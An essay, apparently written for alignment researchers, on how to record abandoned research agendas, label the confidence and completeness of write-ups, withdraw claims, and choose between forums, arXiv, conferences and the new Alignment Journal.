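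technicalities and Stag (2023), in *Appendices to the live agendas*, published the first list under their LessWrong usernames. It has 17 entries, and for about half of them the compilers point to a newer name or a successor rather than a death. They list AI safety via debate, for instance, as having become part of other projects. Two entries end in a question mark. None explains why the work stopped, so the list covers "what is abandoned" reasonably well and leaves out the "why".

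Some approaches listed in the 2023 Graveyard have since returned. Debate was one of them, and the latest review, by Arb Research (2025), lists it as an active agenda with six publications that year. The Graveyard also included quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the best few per cent of their options because the highest-scoring option may exploit an error in the scoring. The 2025 review has an active section on "mild optimisation", which rests on much the same idea. The Graveyard didn't give reasons for its entries, so readers can't use it to check whether the newer work avoids the old problems.

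The second Graveyard, in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), is mostly a list of groups. It includes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, several former OpenAI teams and staff, and MIRI's agent foundations work, with a note that some of those people continue elsewhere. The compilers remark in their editorial that MIRI "is a policy org now". The MIRI entry refers to its older, mostly public agenda. The list doesn't mention the closed programme, which is unsurprising because the compilers used only public information.

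It can be hard to tell which parts of a research effort have ended. The 2024 list includes only the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had tried to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader objected that the team itself had gone too, since its leaders had left and press reports said OpenAI had dissolved it. One of the compilers answered that people elsewhere were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed. A team, its name and its idea can end at different times, and only the end of the idea is evidence about whether it works.

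technicalities and colleagues kept a separate list of agendas that had produced nothing public that year. One was an Anthropic project on getting a model to reason in plain language so that people could check its reasoning. A year later, Arb Research counted 17 publications on monitoring models' written reasoning, which is a closely related aim. A quiet year is evidently poor evidence that an idea has failed.

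The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025, when they also asked people connected with most of the inactive agendas whether the reviewers had missed any work. They still rely on public material, and they found technical critiques "somewhat rare". In two hours, a reviewer can record that an agenda has stopped producing public work, but can't work out why a proof strategy failed if nobody has written down the reason.

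Authors can fill in some of these gaps. The compilers ask for corrections in the comments, and in 2024 they changed several entries within the thread. A researcher who finds their old agenda in the Graveyard could reply with the reason it ended and a link to a longer note. One reader of the 2024 review suggested moving the index to a public repository where people could propose changes to their own entries, and the 2025 edition keeps its data in one.

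Smaller failures need a different solution. These reviews cover research agendas, and the 2024 compilers say they leave out exploratory work that has no manifesto. A theorist who spent eight months trying to define world models without announcing a plan won't appear in any Graveyard. Unless she posts the definitions, nobody else will know there is anything to list.

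## How can a write-up show how confident and how complete it is?

If she does post her definitions, readers will want to know how sure she is about each one and how much of the work she has finished. Confidence and completeness are separate, so a phrase like "rough draft" can't convey both. The lamp counterexample is certain, even though it takes only three lines and would look like a fragment in anyone's notes. A 6,000-word essay on whether AI systems will develop world models like ours can be polished and finished but still be a guess.

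Neither scale measures whether the work is right. Authors can use a label only to report what they believe and why. Wentworth and Lorell were confident in their proof about natural latents and thought it was finished, but it was faulty. Readers could rely more on Harwood and Gillen's unfinished report, because it didn't present numerical results as a theorem.

### Labels that authors already use

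An epistemic status line can state how sure the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post, and what tests its thesis has passed, according to the EA Forum explainer *Epistemic status*. The blogger Scott Alexander was an early user of these lines. *Epistemic Disclosure* gives examples of his that range from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is ...".

Authors can put anything in this line, but facts are best. One writer quoted in the explainer says they spent a year in a junior role at a consulting company and are generalising from five projects, each for a different client. That is much more useful than "moderately confident", because readers can work out how the sample might mislead. The explainer also suggests giving the main reason for believing the conclusion, which may differ from the evidence in the post. For example, an author might cite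 data but believe the conclusion mainly because of one conversation with a professional.

In *Epistemic Effort*, Raemon (2016) proposed that authors report what they did to check an idea. His examples ranged from idle musing and five minutes of serious, timed thought to a literature review and a randomised trial. A theorist can't run a trial on a definition, but could say that she tried it on six cases, spent a day looking for a counterexample, or had someone else check a proof.

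One commenter objected that effort is a poor guide to quality, since five minutes' thought about economics by the economist Robin Hanson would probably be worth more than five hours of research by an average undergraduate. Raemon replied that readers who know Hanson's work can take this into account. They can't do that for an unknown author, who needs the label most. Another commenter wanted authors to say how hard their idea would be to test, on a scale from "trivial" to "never". This may be the thread's best suggestion for conceptual work, since "you can check this with pen and paper in ten minutes" gives a stranger a reason to start.

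*[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (Raemon, 2018) later suggested that LessWrong add a field for the status line. The top commenter would support this only if people had to choose a status from a list. A list makes posts easier to compare, but it doesn't allow a status as specific as "five projects, each for a different client".

The essayist Gwern rates completeness and confidence separately. *About This Website* describes one tag for completion, with the values "notes", "draft", "in progress" and "finished", and another for confidence, with eight values from "certain" to "impossible". A third tag rates the topic's importance from 0 to 10. His *Design Graveyard* (2010), a page about website features he tried and abandoned, is marked "finished", "highly likely" and 2 for importance, so readers can quickly see that the account is complete and probably right but not very important. An essay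 can also be tagged as finished when its idea is unlikely, and Gwern thinks such an essay can be worth writing if the potential benefit is large enough.

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote "Reasoning Transparency", a guide for Open Philanthropy, to help readers tell how much an analysis should change their minds. He advised authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, point out which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. For example, the support might be a simple argument that seems robust, a complex one that seems questionable, or only a vague impression from talking to experts.

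His extreme example is a review of a malaria charity with 125 endnotes, which he thought would take most analysts more effort than it was worth. Some of his own habits take much less. He wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim he had taken from other people's reviews. In a report on insomnia treatments, he called his list of about 70 systematic reviews fairly complete and added a footnote saying he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five of a specified kind. A reader could show that his estimate was wrong by finding five or more that he had missed.

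### Two informative headers and an opaque one

Nanda opened *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a draft from his time as an intern at DeepMind, with his intended audience, the phrase "My best guess", and an estimate of about 20 hours' work and 20 readers. The numbers are more informative than the phrase, which could mean almost anything. Twenty hours isn't long enough to study a whole field in depth, but 20 readers is a lot for a draft, so they had probably caught the mistakes any insider would notice. He also declared a conflict of interest in the section on interpretability, a field he had just started working in. It would have helped to know which parts the readers were qualified to judge and whether they agreed with him.

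Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, reported spending about 75 hours on a similar survey and said that Thomas had written roughly 85% of it. They also warned that the opinions were their "independent impressions", meaning what each thought before giving full weight to other people's disagreement. Their all-things-considered views were much less certain. Without that warning, a reader might have taken their opinions as a summary of what the field believed.

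They were just as open in the body of the survey, where Thomas said he was about 95% confident that deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) would scale to human-level general AI, and Eli said more than 80%. Thomas also began his summary of one researcher's work by saying he hadn't read all of it, which readers need to know before they read the summary.

*Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) includes the line "Epistemic Status: Palimpsest". A palimpsest is a manuscript page that has been scraped clean and written over, with traces of the old text still visible. Perhaps Shimi meant that he had rewritten the post many times, but readers can't tell from the label whether he trusted the result.

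He didn't give most of the missing information until a few paragraphs later. The post was the current best guess of a three-person team at Conjecture, based on interviews with a handful of alignment researchers. He explained who had contributed which idea, and that "we" meant the team's opinion while "I" meant only his. He could have written, "This is our current best guess, based on a few interviews. We have only just started trying it with researchers."

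### The argument over speculative mathematics

Mathematicians argued publicly about labels long before LessWrong existed. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn responded to physicists such as Edward Witten, who were using intuition to produce striking mathematical claims, often without proof. Jaffe and Quinn called such work "theoretical" mathematics, by analogy with theoretical physics, and compared proof to experiment. They agreed that speculation could be very valuable, and pointed to conjectures that had inspired whole fields.

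They worried about people presenting speculation as established fact. Without proofs to correct them, theorists could make serious mistakes. Other mathematicians wouldn't know which results they could safely build on, and students would copy the glamorous style without learning the discipline behind it.

Their most interesting worry was about credit. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof, anyone who spends two years completing it is seen as merely filling in the details, but if it is announced as a conjecture, whoever proves it gets most of the credit. Calling the claim a theorem can therefore leave a "dead area", where nobody finishes the work because they would gain little from it.

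Jaffe and Quinn asked for "truth in advertising". They wanted speculative papers to use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". They also wanted a word like "speculative" in the title, so that anyone citing the paper would repeat the warning. They argued that a major share of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof.

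One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, whose geometrization theorem described the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They admired the insight but complained that he had never fully published the proof, and that this made the claim a roadblock for many researchers. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston replied that he had a complete proof and had checked it carefully, but had trouble conveying it because it drew on so many fields. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. He had sent notes to about 1,200 people, who told him that the notes were inspiring and that a seminar could spend three weeks on the details of one section.

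Thurston feared that sorting work into speculation and proof would encourage mathematicians to count theorems, when their real aim was to help people understand mathematics. His own experience was a counterexample to the idea that rigour keeps a field healthy. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in the conventional style. The proofs were correct and properly labelled, but within a couple of years people were leaving, and the field emptied. He thought the papers were too hard for newcomers to learn from, and that others saw little credit left to win.

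Another critic, writing in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, said the proposed discipline already existed as applied mathematics, and compared the plan to charging a toll on one of the few good bridges between fields. The geometer Michael Atiyah feared that so much caution would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age".

In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but thought he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling and from proof in the written record. They seem to be right. Thurston had used Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how quickly experts can recognise a sound proof from its main ideas. But the proof had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. Since the experts had been right about the approach but wrong about the details, a good label would state confidence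 in each separately.

Thurston's point still matters because a reader can know that a result is proved without understanding it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget Thurston was defending his own work, but his experience with foliations is good evidence whatever his motive. An author can follow both sides' advice by labelling a theorem correctly and then explaining in ordinary language why it is true.

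Jaffe and Quinn wanted to protect a mathematical literature in which readers could assume that published theorems were sound. Readers of alignment forums don't make that assumption about a stranger's post, so its author has as much reason to point out the solid parts as to warn about the weak ones.

### Why one label for a whole text can mislead

Suppose an argument has five steps, and the author thinks each is 85% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. She is fairly confident in each step, so she writes "Epistemic status: fairly confident" at the top. But by her own estimates, the chance that all five steps hold is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so the argument is more likely than not to fail somewhere.

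She could write "44%" instead, but that wouldn't show which steps are doubtful. An argument with four steps at 99% and one at 46% also comes to about 44%. A critic should start with the weak step in that argument, but has no obvious place to start in hers.

A conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails. Suppose a researcher is 44% confident that her argument holds, and thinks the conclusion would still have a 25% chance of being true if it didn't. Her confidence in the conclusion should then be about 58%. If the top of the page says only "44% confident", readers can't tell whether the number refers to the argument or, mistakenly, to the conclusion.

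Multiplying probabilities can make any argument look hopeless if it is cut into enough steps. Ten steps at 85% each come to about 20%, but the sixth might deserve 98% if the first five hold. The author should reconsider each number on the assumption that every earlier step is true, and treat the product as a rough check on her own sense of confidence.

### Marking single claims

A short text can carry a mark on every important claim. Four words are probably enough for most conceptual work:

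| Mark | What the author has | Example | What a critic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | A full derivation from stated assumptions | An agent that always presses left reveals nothing about *p* | Find a bad step or reject an assumption |
| Argued | Reasons that fall short of a proof | A useful definition of a world model should exclude thermostats | Find a case where the reasons apply but the conclusion seems wrong |
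| Conjectured | An exact statement without a proof | There is always a deterministic natural latent with at most twice the stochastic error | Prove it or find a counterexample |
| Guessed | A hunch | Large neural networks will have simpler world models than small ones | Ask for a more exact version |

These marks don't form a single scale of confidence. An author may be 95% sure of a conjecture she has tested on thousands of cases, but only 60% sure of a claim she has spent three pages arguing for. Where her level of confidence matters, she can state it as a percentage.

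An author who writes "proved" should also say how the proof was checked and what it assumes. A proof that only its author has read is much less reliable than one that a second person has spent 20 hours checking, or one that a computer has checked in Lean. If the proof depends on an unproven lemma, she should write "proved, assuming Lemma 2". Jaffe and Quinn accepted such conditional results, and mathematicians have derived many results from the Riemann hypothesis without knowing whether it is true.

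In a longer text, stating a confidence level for every sentence would be tedious. It makes more sense to do so for the three or four claims on which the conclusion depends, and to use ordinary words like "probably" and "I suspect" for the rest.

### Do status lines excuse careless work?

Someone who writes "just rough thoughts" may feel free to skip an hour of checking, and there is some evidence that labels lower the bar in this way. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) describes adopting such labels as a "hack" to publish half-baked ideas that would otherwise have been too uncomfortable to share. The post began as a rambling spoken draft and was read over once for minor edits, as stated at the top.

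The author still defended the practice as honest, and readers had praised it. The label is an improvement if the author would otherwise have posted the same draft without a warning, but readers lose something if the author would otherwise have spent another day checking it. We can't tell from one person's account which is more common.

Reporting effort can also make people work harder. Raemon had planned to write two quick paragraphs for *Epistemic Effort*, but realised he ought to follow his own advice. He spent five minutes thinking about possible problems and listed several in the post, including the risk that people would make a token effort and give it an impressive name.

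Some commenters worried that honest labels would put people off writing. Admitting that a short post took all day can be embarrassing, and "thought about it for five minutes" looks bad to outsiders even if the author has years of relevant experience. An author can avoid some of this by also mentioning that experience.

Saying that a check wasn't done is a poor excuse for skipping it if it would have been quick. "I haven't looked for earlier work" is honest, but a ten-minute search would have been better. "I haven't tried to extend this to agents that build other agents" is easier to justify, since that might take months. A reasonable rule is to do any check that takes less time than a reader would need to discover that it's missing, and to label the rest as not done.

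### Do readers take any notice?

The EA Forum explainer warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions too easily even with a disclaimer at the top, particularly if the author has some status. The author, meanwhile, may feel that they have "caveated their writing enough". A precise number can even backfire, because someone who writes "60% confident" above 5,000 words of relentless argument may come across as careful and so persuade people more.

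Psychologists have tested how people respond to stated uncertainty, mostly in news and forecasts. None of the studies below looked at forum posts. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as unemployment or global warming, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

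In 11 experiments published in 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons gave 4,806 participants advice about uncertain events. Participants made their own forecasts, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. Writing "I think this is about 70% likely" should therefore do little harm to an author's credibility, while "I'm really not sure about any of this" may do more.

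Words for confidence can also mean different things to different people. A commenter on *Epistemic Effort* gave an example from intelligence work. In 1951, American analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

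David Budescu and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2014 study covering 24 countries. They asked people to interpret sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Readers tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. An author can do the same by writing "likely (about 70%)".

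A 2010 experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues bears more directly on the worry about disclaimers. Participants read a fictional news report that later corrected one of its own claims, and many still used the false claim when answering questions about the report. A specific warning beforehand about this tendency helped somewhat, and a general reminder that the media don't always check their facts helped less, but neither eliminated the effect.

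Readers notice uncertainty, at least when asked about it, but a vague warning at the top probably does little to change how they use a claim 2,000 words later. Repeating the doubt next to the claim seems sensible. Repeating it in the conclusion also helps, since people are most likely to quote that part.

### A note before and after labelling

Here is an invented note on the lamp and its two buttons, as someone might first write it:

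> **Capable agents reveal their world models**
>
> An agent can do one task perfectly without revealing what it knows about anything else. But when an agent faces many choices, the ones it makes show how likely it thinks each action is to work, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. General AI systems face a huge variety of choices, so we will be able to read their world models from their behaviour, which makes them safer than narrow systems.

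It reads smoothly, and every sentence sounds equally certain. The next version contains the same ideas:

> **Lotteries can reveal what an agent knows about a button (partly conjecture)**
>
> The two proofs are complete. The rest is a sketch, and I don't plan to work on it before the summer.
>
> I spent about ten hours on this. A friend with a mathematics degree checked the proofs, but nobody who works on alignment has read any of it.
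>
> A machine's left button always lights a lamp. Its right button does so with probability *p*.
>
> 1. *Proved:* If an agent only has to light the lamp and always presses left, its behaviour reveals nothing about *p*.
> 2. *Proved:* Suppose the agent must choose between the right button and lotteries with known odds of lighting the lamp, and always takes the better option. Then ten well-chosen lotteries narrow *p* down to a range about 0.001 wide, because each choice halves the range.
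> 3. *Conjectured (80%):* With more lotteries, this also works for an agent that takes the worse option at random one time in ten.
> 4. *Argued (50%):* The ordinary tasks of a general AI system contain enough choices like these to replace the lotteries. My reason is that most jobs involve weighing a familiar option against an uncertain one.
> 5. *Guessed:* If so, general systems will be easier to make safe than narrow ones.
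>
> I would change my mind about claim 4 if I saw a realistic set of tasks that an agent can do perfectly by behaving the same way whether *p* is 0.2 or 0.7.

The second version is more than twice as long and much less exciting. But a mathematician can go straight to claim 3, and someone who studies real AI systems can attack claim 4 without reading the proofs. The author also had to notice that she has no argument for claim 5, which was the climax of the first version.

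Without the line about review, "a friend checked it" could suggest that the friend endorsed everything. If the reviewer disagreed with claim 4, the author should say so, with the reviewer's permission. The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts let reviewers speak directly to readers, but few forum authors have anything like that.

A shorter write-up needs fewer labels. For a single hunch in a quick take, the label "Half-Baked Idea" and a sentence about what would refute the hunch may be enough.

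### Marking a note as superseded or withdrawn

Labels go out of date. Nanda added a line at the top of his draft, above the old "My best guess", saying that he had published part of it, abandoned the rest, and now considered it extremely out of date. The line would have been even more useful with a date and a link to the published part.

Claim 3 in the sample note probably wouldn't last a week. A reader could point out that one can offer each lottery 21 times and take the agent's majority answer. If its mistakes are independent, that answer will be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. The author could then add at the top:

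> *Updated 4 March:* A commenter has proved claim 3, assuming that the agent's mistakes are independent and allowing a tiny chance of error.

If she later writes a better version of the whole note, she should mark the old one as superseded and link to the replacement. She should also say whether the old text contains any known mistakes, because readers can't tell from the label alone whether they can still cite it.

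She should withdraw a claim when she no longer stands by it, even if she has nothing to replace it with:

> *Partly withdrawn 9 May:* Claim 4 is wrong. A reader described a warehouse robot that can do its job perfectly using only reliable actions, so its behaviour is the same whatever *p* is. Claim 5 depended on claim 4, so I no longer believe claim 5 either. The two proofs and the update to claim 3 still stand.

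The explanation is worth the extra sentences. When Ecker and his colleagues combined their specific warning with a plausible alternative to the false claim, participants relied on the claim even less. The explanation also keeps readers from rejecting the proofs along with the bad argument.

Waiting too long to withdraw a claim can hold up other people's work. Jaffe and Quinn report that two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced in 1973 that they had established a widely conjectured result in quantum field theory. Two years later, no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues went back to work on the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. Dobrushin and Minlos published their retraction a couple of years after that. Since a withdrawn claim can still be true, as this one was, the notice should say whether the author thinks the claim is false or only that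 it hasn't been proved.

She should leave the original text in place below the notice, since replies and later posts may refer to it. If she withdraws the main claim, she should also put "Withdrawn" in the title, because many people will see only the title in a list or a link. A quick take has no title, so the notice has to be its first line.

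## Forum, preprint or journal: where does unfinished or negative work belong?

An author can add a withdrawal notice to a forum post in a minute. Journal articles are supposed to stay as the editors accepted them, so a journal would be a poor place for the whole lamp note, which needed two corrections by May. The two proofs might suit a journal because nobody had to change them.

Venues also differ in speed, in how closely anyone checks the work, and in how easily someone without an institution can use them:

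| Venue | Time until others can read it | Who checks it | Can the author change it? | Access without an affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Minutes, or a few days for newcomers | Whoever is interested, possibly nobody | Yes, at any time | Open, but moderators screen first posts |
| arXiv | Usually a few days | Moderators, who don't check proofs | Yes, but old versions stay online | A first-time author needs an endorser |
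| Conference | Three months or more after a yearly deadline | A few reviewers, often in a hurry | Not after the final version | Open, sometimes with a delay for new accounts |
| Alignment Journal | As soon as the preprint is up | Two or three paid reviewers | Not after publication | Open, but the paper needs a preprint |

The conference figure comes from AAAI, a large AI conference with a track for alignment papers. Papers for its 2026 meeting were due on 1 August 2025, and authors received final decisions on 8 November, 14 weeks later. Anyone who missed the deadline had to find another conference or wait a year.

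Algorithmic Learning Theory is a specialist conference for theorems about learning. Its *Submission instructions* set no page limit, though reviewers may stop reading after 12 pages. Authors submit through the OpenReview website, which can take up to two weeks to approve a new account registered without an institutional email address. An independent author who signed up ten days before the deadline of 12 October 2026 could have missed it.

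Formal review isn't always deeper than a forum discussion. *The case for a journal of AI alignment* argued that authors who use only arXiv or the Alignment Forum find it hard to get deep feedback. A commenter with a few physics publications replied that the only useful thing a reviewer had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation. The natural latents proof probably got a closer check on LessWrong than most papers get anywhere, because Harwood and Gillen wanted to build on it. But a proof that nobody wants to build on may go unchecked, so its author has more to gain from a reviewer who has agreed to read it.

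### Between a blog post and a conference paper

Suppose the theorist who studies world models writes 25 pages in which she argues that the usual definition is wrong, proposes another, and proves two theorems about it. On LessWrong, most people would read the introduction and few would check the proofs. A reviewer for a machine-learning conference might ask where the experiments are. Editors at a philosophy journal might like the argument but have no reviewer who knows why alignment researchers need the definition.

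The Alignment Journal's organisers make the same complaint about existing venues. They say that machine-learning conferences favour short-term capabilities over long-term understanding, and often don't support research outside conventional computer science. They think traditional journals are slow and unfamiliar with alignment. Workshops take some good papers, but they filter poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't give authors a formal publication. The organisers have an interest in promoting their own journal, but adamShimi reported the same trouble with conferences in 2021, long before the journal existed.

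### Nine papers in eight months

The journal's trial run was the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research that drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a report by its organisers, says the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which they call "silly".

The organizers had little experience of reviewing, and it wasn't anyone's main job. They had also asked each author to review two other submissions, chosen at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. Keeping to a consistent standard was harder than the organizers expected. They had mainly worried that too few people would submit, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good.

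For the second issue, tied to the August 2025 ODYSSEY conference, they aimed to finish reviews within two months and offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered another $100 to whoever wrote a public summary of the paper. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, the cost came to about $850 a paper, including the summary.

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suspected that they should have paid for the whole exchange with authors, not just the report, though reviewers also no longer had a deadline once the conference ended. When the organisers described this, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them about the payment, so ODYSSEY is weak evidence that payment improves reviews.

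The proceedings suited unfinished work because authors could publish the same paper elsewhere before or afterwards. A theorist could therefore get a partial result reviewed and still publish the complete one later. The organisers also welcomed surveys and taxonomies, and cared less about novelty than about whether a few researchers would find a paper much more useful than existing work.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

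The Alignment Journal asks for claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. According to its statement of scope, such a claim can be a theorem, a formal framework, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It welcomes experiments that test such claims.

The editors say they would like more negative results and list four kinds: impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". The last condition excludes approaches that people dropped without being able to say why.

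A paper must then meet three criteria. The first is correctness, which covers honesty about weaknesses as well as proofs and arguments. A serious caveat must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary. For example, an author can't claim a general impossibility result on the first page and wait until page 19 to say that it applies only to agents with one task.

The second is insight, meaning that the paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. It doesn't have to be strictly new, because the editors will take work that translates or synthesises existing ideas. This gives people a place to publish the distillation that Olah and Carter thought researchers undervalued.

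The third criterion, value, is probably the hardest for a negative result to meet. The paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read *now*. The editors say that being useful to someone at some time isn't enough, and they send such papers to arXiv or to journals that judge only correctness. A report on a failed definition could pass if three people are about to build on that definition, since those three should probably read it before anything else. An equally sound report on a definition that everyone dropped in 2019 probably wouldn't pass. The author therefore needs to say who is likely to repeat the mistake.

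Editors decline some papers without sending them to reviewers, including benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". An agenda that makes such a contribution can still qualify for review, but a list of problems, however sensible, is unlikely to. An author whose agenda contains one good theorem would do better to submit the theorem alone.

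The journal is also archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. They may submit an expanded version of a workshop or conference paper if it adds something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Adding proofs left out of the earlier version doesn't count.

A fixed record suits some results much better than others. The ILIAD organisers had considered "living" papers, which authors could update after publication while the reviewed version stayed available, but the Alignment Journal chose a fixed version. If Lorell had published his first bound for natural latents there, the published bound would have been out of date as soon as a reader improved it.

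### Reviewer abstracts

A reviewer abstract is a public summary of a paper's contribution, caveats and audience, written by one of its reviewers. The journal publishes one beside the authors' abstract for each accepted paper. Most journals keep the reviews private, so readers learn that a paper was accepted but not what weaknesses its reviewers found.

ODYSSEY's instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to avoid an overall verdict and describe weaknesses so that readers could judge for themselves. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Herrmann explained that the theorems need strong assumptions, including that instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He warned that people hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs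 "anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution was to clarify concepts. Rif Saurous reviewed a model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow, and pointed out that the paper never explains why those abilities appear so suddenly.

Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. If they can't get an editor or reviewer to change something they dislike, they can withdraw the paper before publication. The organisers expected arguments about this at ODYSSEY and saw very few.

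Negative results may benefit most from reviewer abstracts, because readers so often overstate what such results show. A reviewer abstract for "Corrigibility" could have stated the limits of the paper's result, and later authors who cited it would have had less excuse for overstating it.

### What would a reviewer earn?

The journal proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and gave this schedule as a starting point:

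- $100, plus $20 a page without appendices
- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted after three weeks, would earn $600, made up of $500 for the review and $100 for speed. An excellent review submitted after two weeks would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the reviewer abstract, with $1,000 for the review, $200 for speed and $300 for the abstract. The journal's homepage now confirms that it pays reviewers and gives a bonus for early reviews, but it lists no amounts.

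Paying by the page makes short papers cheap to review, and many counterexamples are short. But if a three-page proof took a reviewer 20 hours, the time Harwood and Gillen needed to find the natural latents flaw, an ordinary review would pay $160 before any speed bonus, or $8 an hour. Theorists also tend to put their proofs in appendices, which earn the reviewer nothing. The organisers have said they may count pages differently in such cases, and they expect to change the scheme as they see its effects. Paying by the hour might be fairer for difficult proofs, although an editor would have to trust the reviewer's timesheet.

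### Has a negative result appeared yet?

*The Alignment Journal* first invited selected authors and planned to let everyone submit in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that submissions were open.

The Alignment Journal hadn't published anything by then, so no negative result had appeared in it. Its homepage listed four papers under review. One extends a theorem about world models to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them, which is close to the project Cifuentes described. Another gives conditions under which a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can still keep an agent's actions safe.

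The other two papers are closer to negative results. "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" studies when an agent could pass an idealised test of its values and still cause a catastrophe once it optimises hard enough. "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" reviews 23 ways of controlling a superintelligent AI and focuses on their limitations, though it finds several of them promising. Neither abstract describes a formalisation that the paper's author tried and abandoned. Four papers are too few to show whether people will submit such reports.

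Two of the four papers had no reviewers yet. The site lets researchers nominate themselves, which may help with obscure topics. But anyone watching the list can work out when the journal has rejected a paper. The organisers planned to add papers only after an editor's first check, so an author whose paper fails at that stage should be able to keep the rejection private.

### Speculative philosophy and deposits

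When the organisers announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including work that isn't clear even to its author. The commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and lack basic concepts, so a journal that insisted on settled ideas would miss them.

Riedel, one of the two managing editors, was sympathetic but cautious. He thought the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal among mathematicians. He said separate sections for mathematical and philosophical papers might help, but would be hard to get right at the start. He asked for a list of philosophical papers that the journal ought to publish. The commenter suggested one by Yudkowsky on decision theory, and admitted that their own essays probably couldn't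 be published in a journal.

The journal's published scope includes moral philosophy, and arguments don't need mathematics, but they must be precise enough to be wrong. That rule seems right to me for a journal, since a reviewer can't check an idea that its author can't yet state. It leaves the most speculative work on forums and personal blogs.

Another commenter proposed a deposit to keep out worthless machine-written papers. Each author would put down as much money as reviewers would want to be paid for rejecting the paper as junk. Someone replying for the journal liked the idea "aesthetically" but expected universities and other research bureaucracies to object. The commenter then suggested asking only independent researchers for the deposit.

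That would be a bad rule because it would charge the people who can least afford the deposit and who, without feedback, can't judge how likely they are to get it back. It would also fit poorly with the journal's plan to charge authors no fees and to accept submissions regardless of affiliation.

Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about $700 but waives the fee for anyone who asks. As far as he knew, it hadn't been overrun with submissions, and rejection by editors seemed to be enough to manage them. But *Quantum* takes its papers from arXiv, which has already turned some authors away. The Alignment Journal's preprint requirement may give it similar protection, while making it harder for outsiders to submit.

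A reader commenting on *An Alignment Journal*, the post about the Alignment Journal's features, wanted a filter for low-quality AI text from the start because they expected the problem to grow. Riedel replied that editors would reject such papers by hand for now. The journal's tentative policy lets authors use AI freely but holds them responsible for every claim. A detector's score may prompt an editor to look more closely, but it isn't enough on its own to reject a paper. Someone who needs a model's help to write clear English may therefore find the journal easier to deal with than LessWrong.

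### Getting onto arXiv

Submissions to the journal must already be on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv, under the author's name. For most technical work on alignment, that means arXiv.

Anyone submitting to arXiv for the first time needs endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was usually enough. arXiv now also expects these submitters to have an earlier paper there in the same field. Anyone who doesn't qualify needs a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. Independent researchers already needed one, so the change has little direct effect on them, but they now compete with more students for endorsers' attention.

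An arXiv endorser doesn't have to check the proofs, only whether the paper belongs in the subject area. An author can reasonably ask someone whose work the paper discusses, in a short message that states the main result. An author who has posted the result on a forum can also ask anyone who left a serious technical comment and publishes on arXiv.

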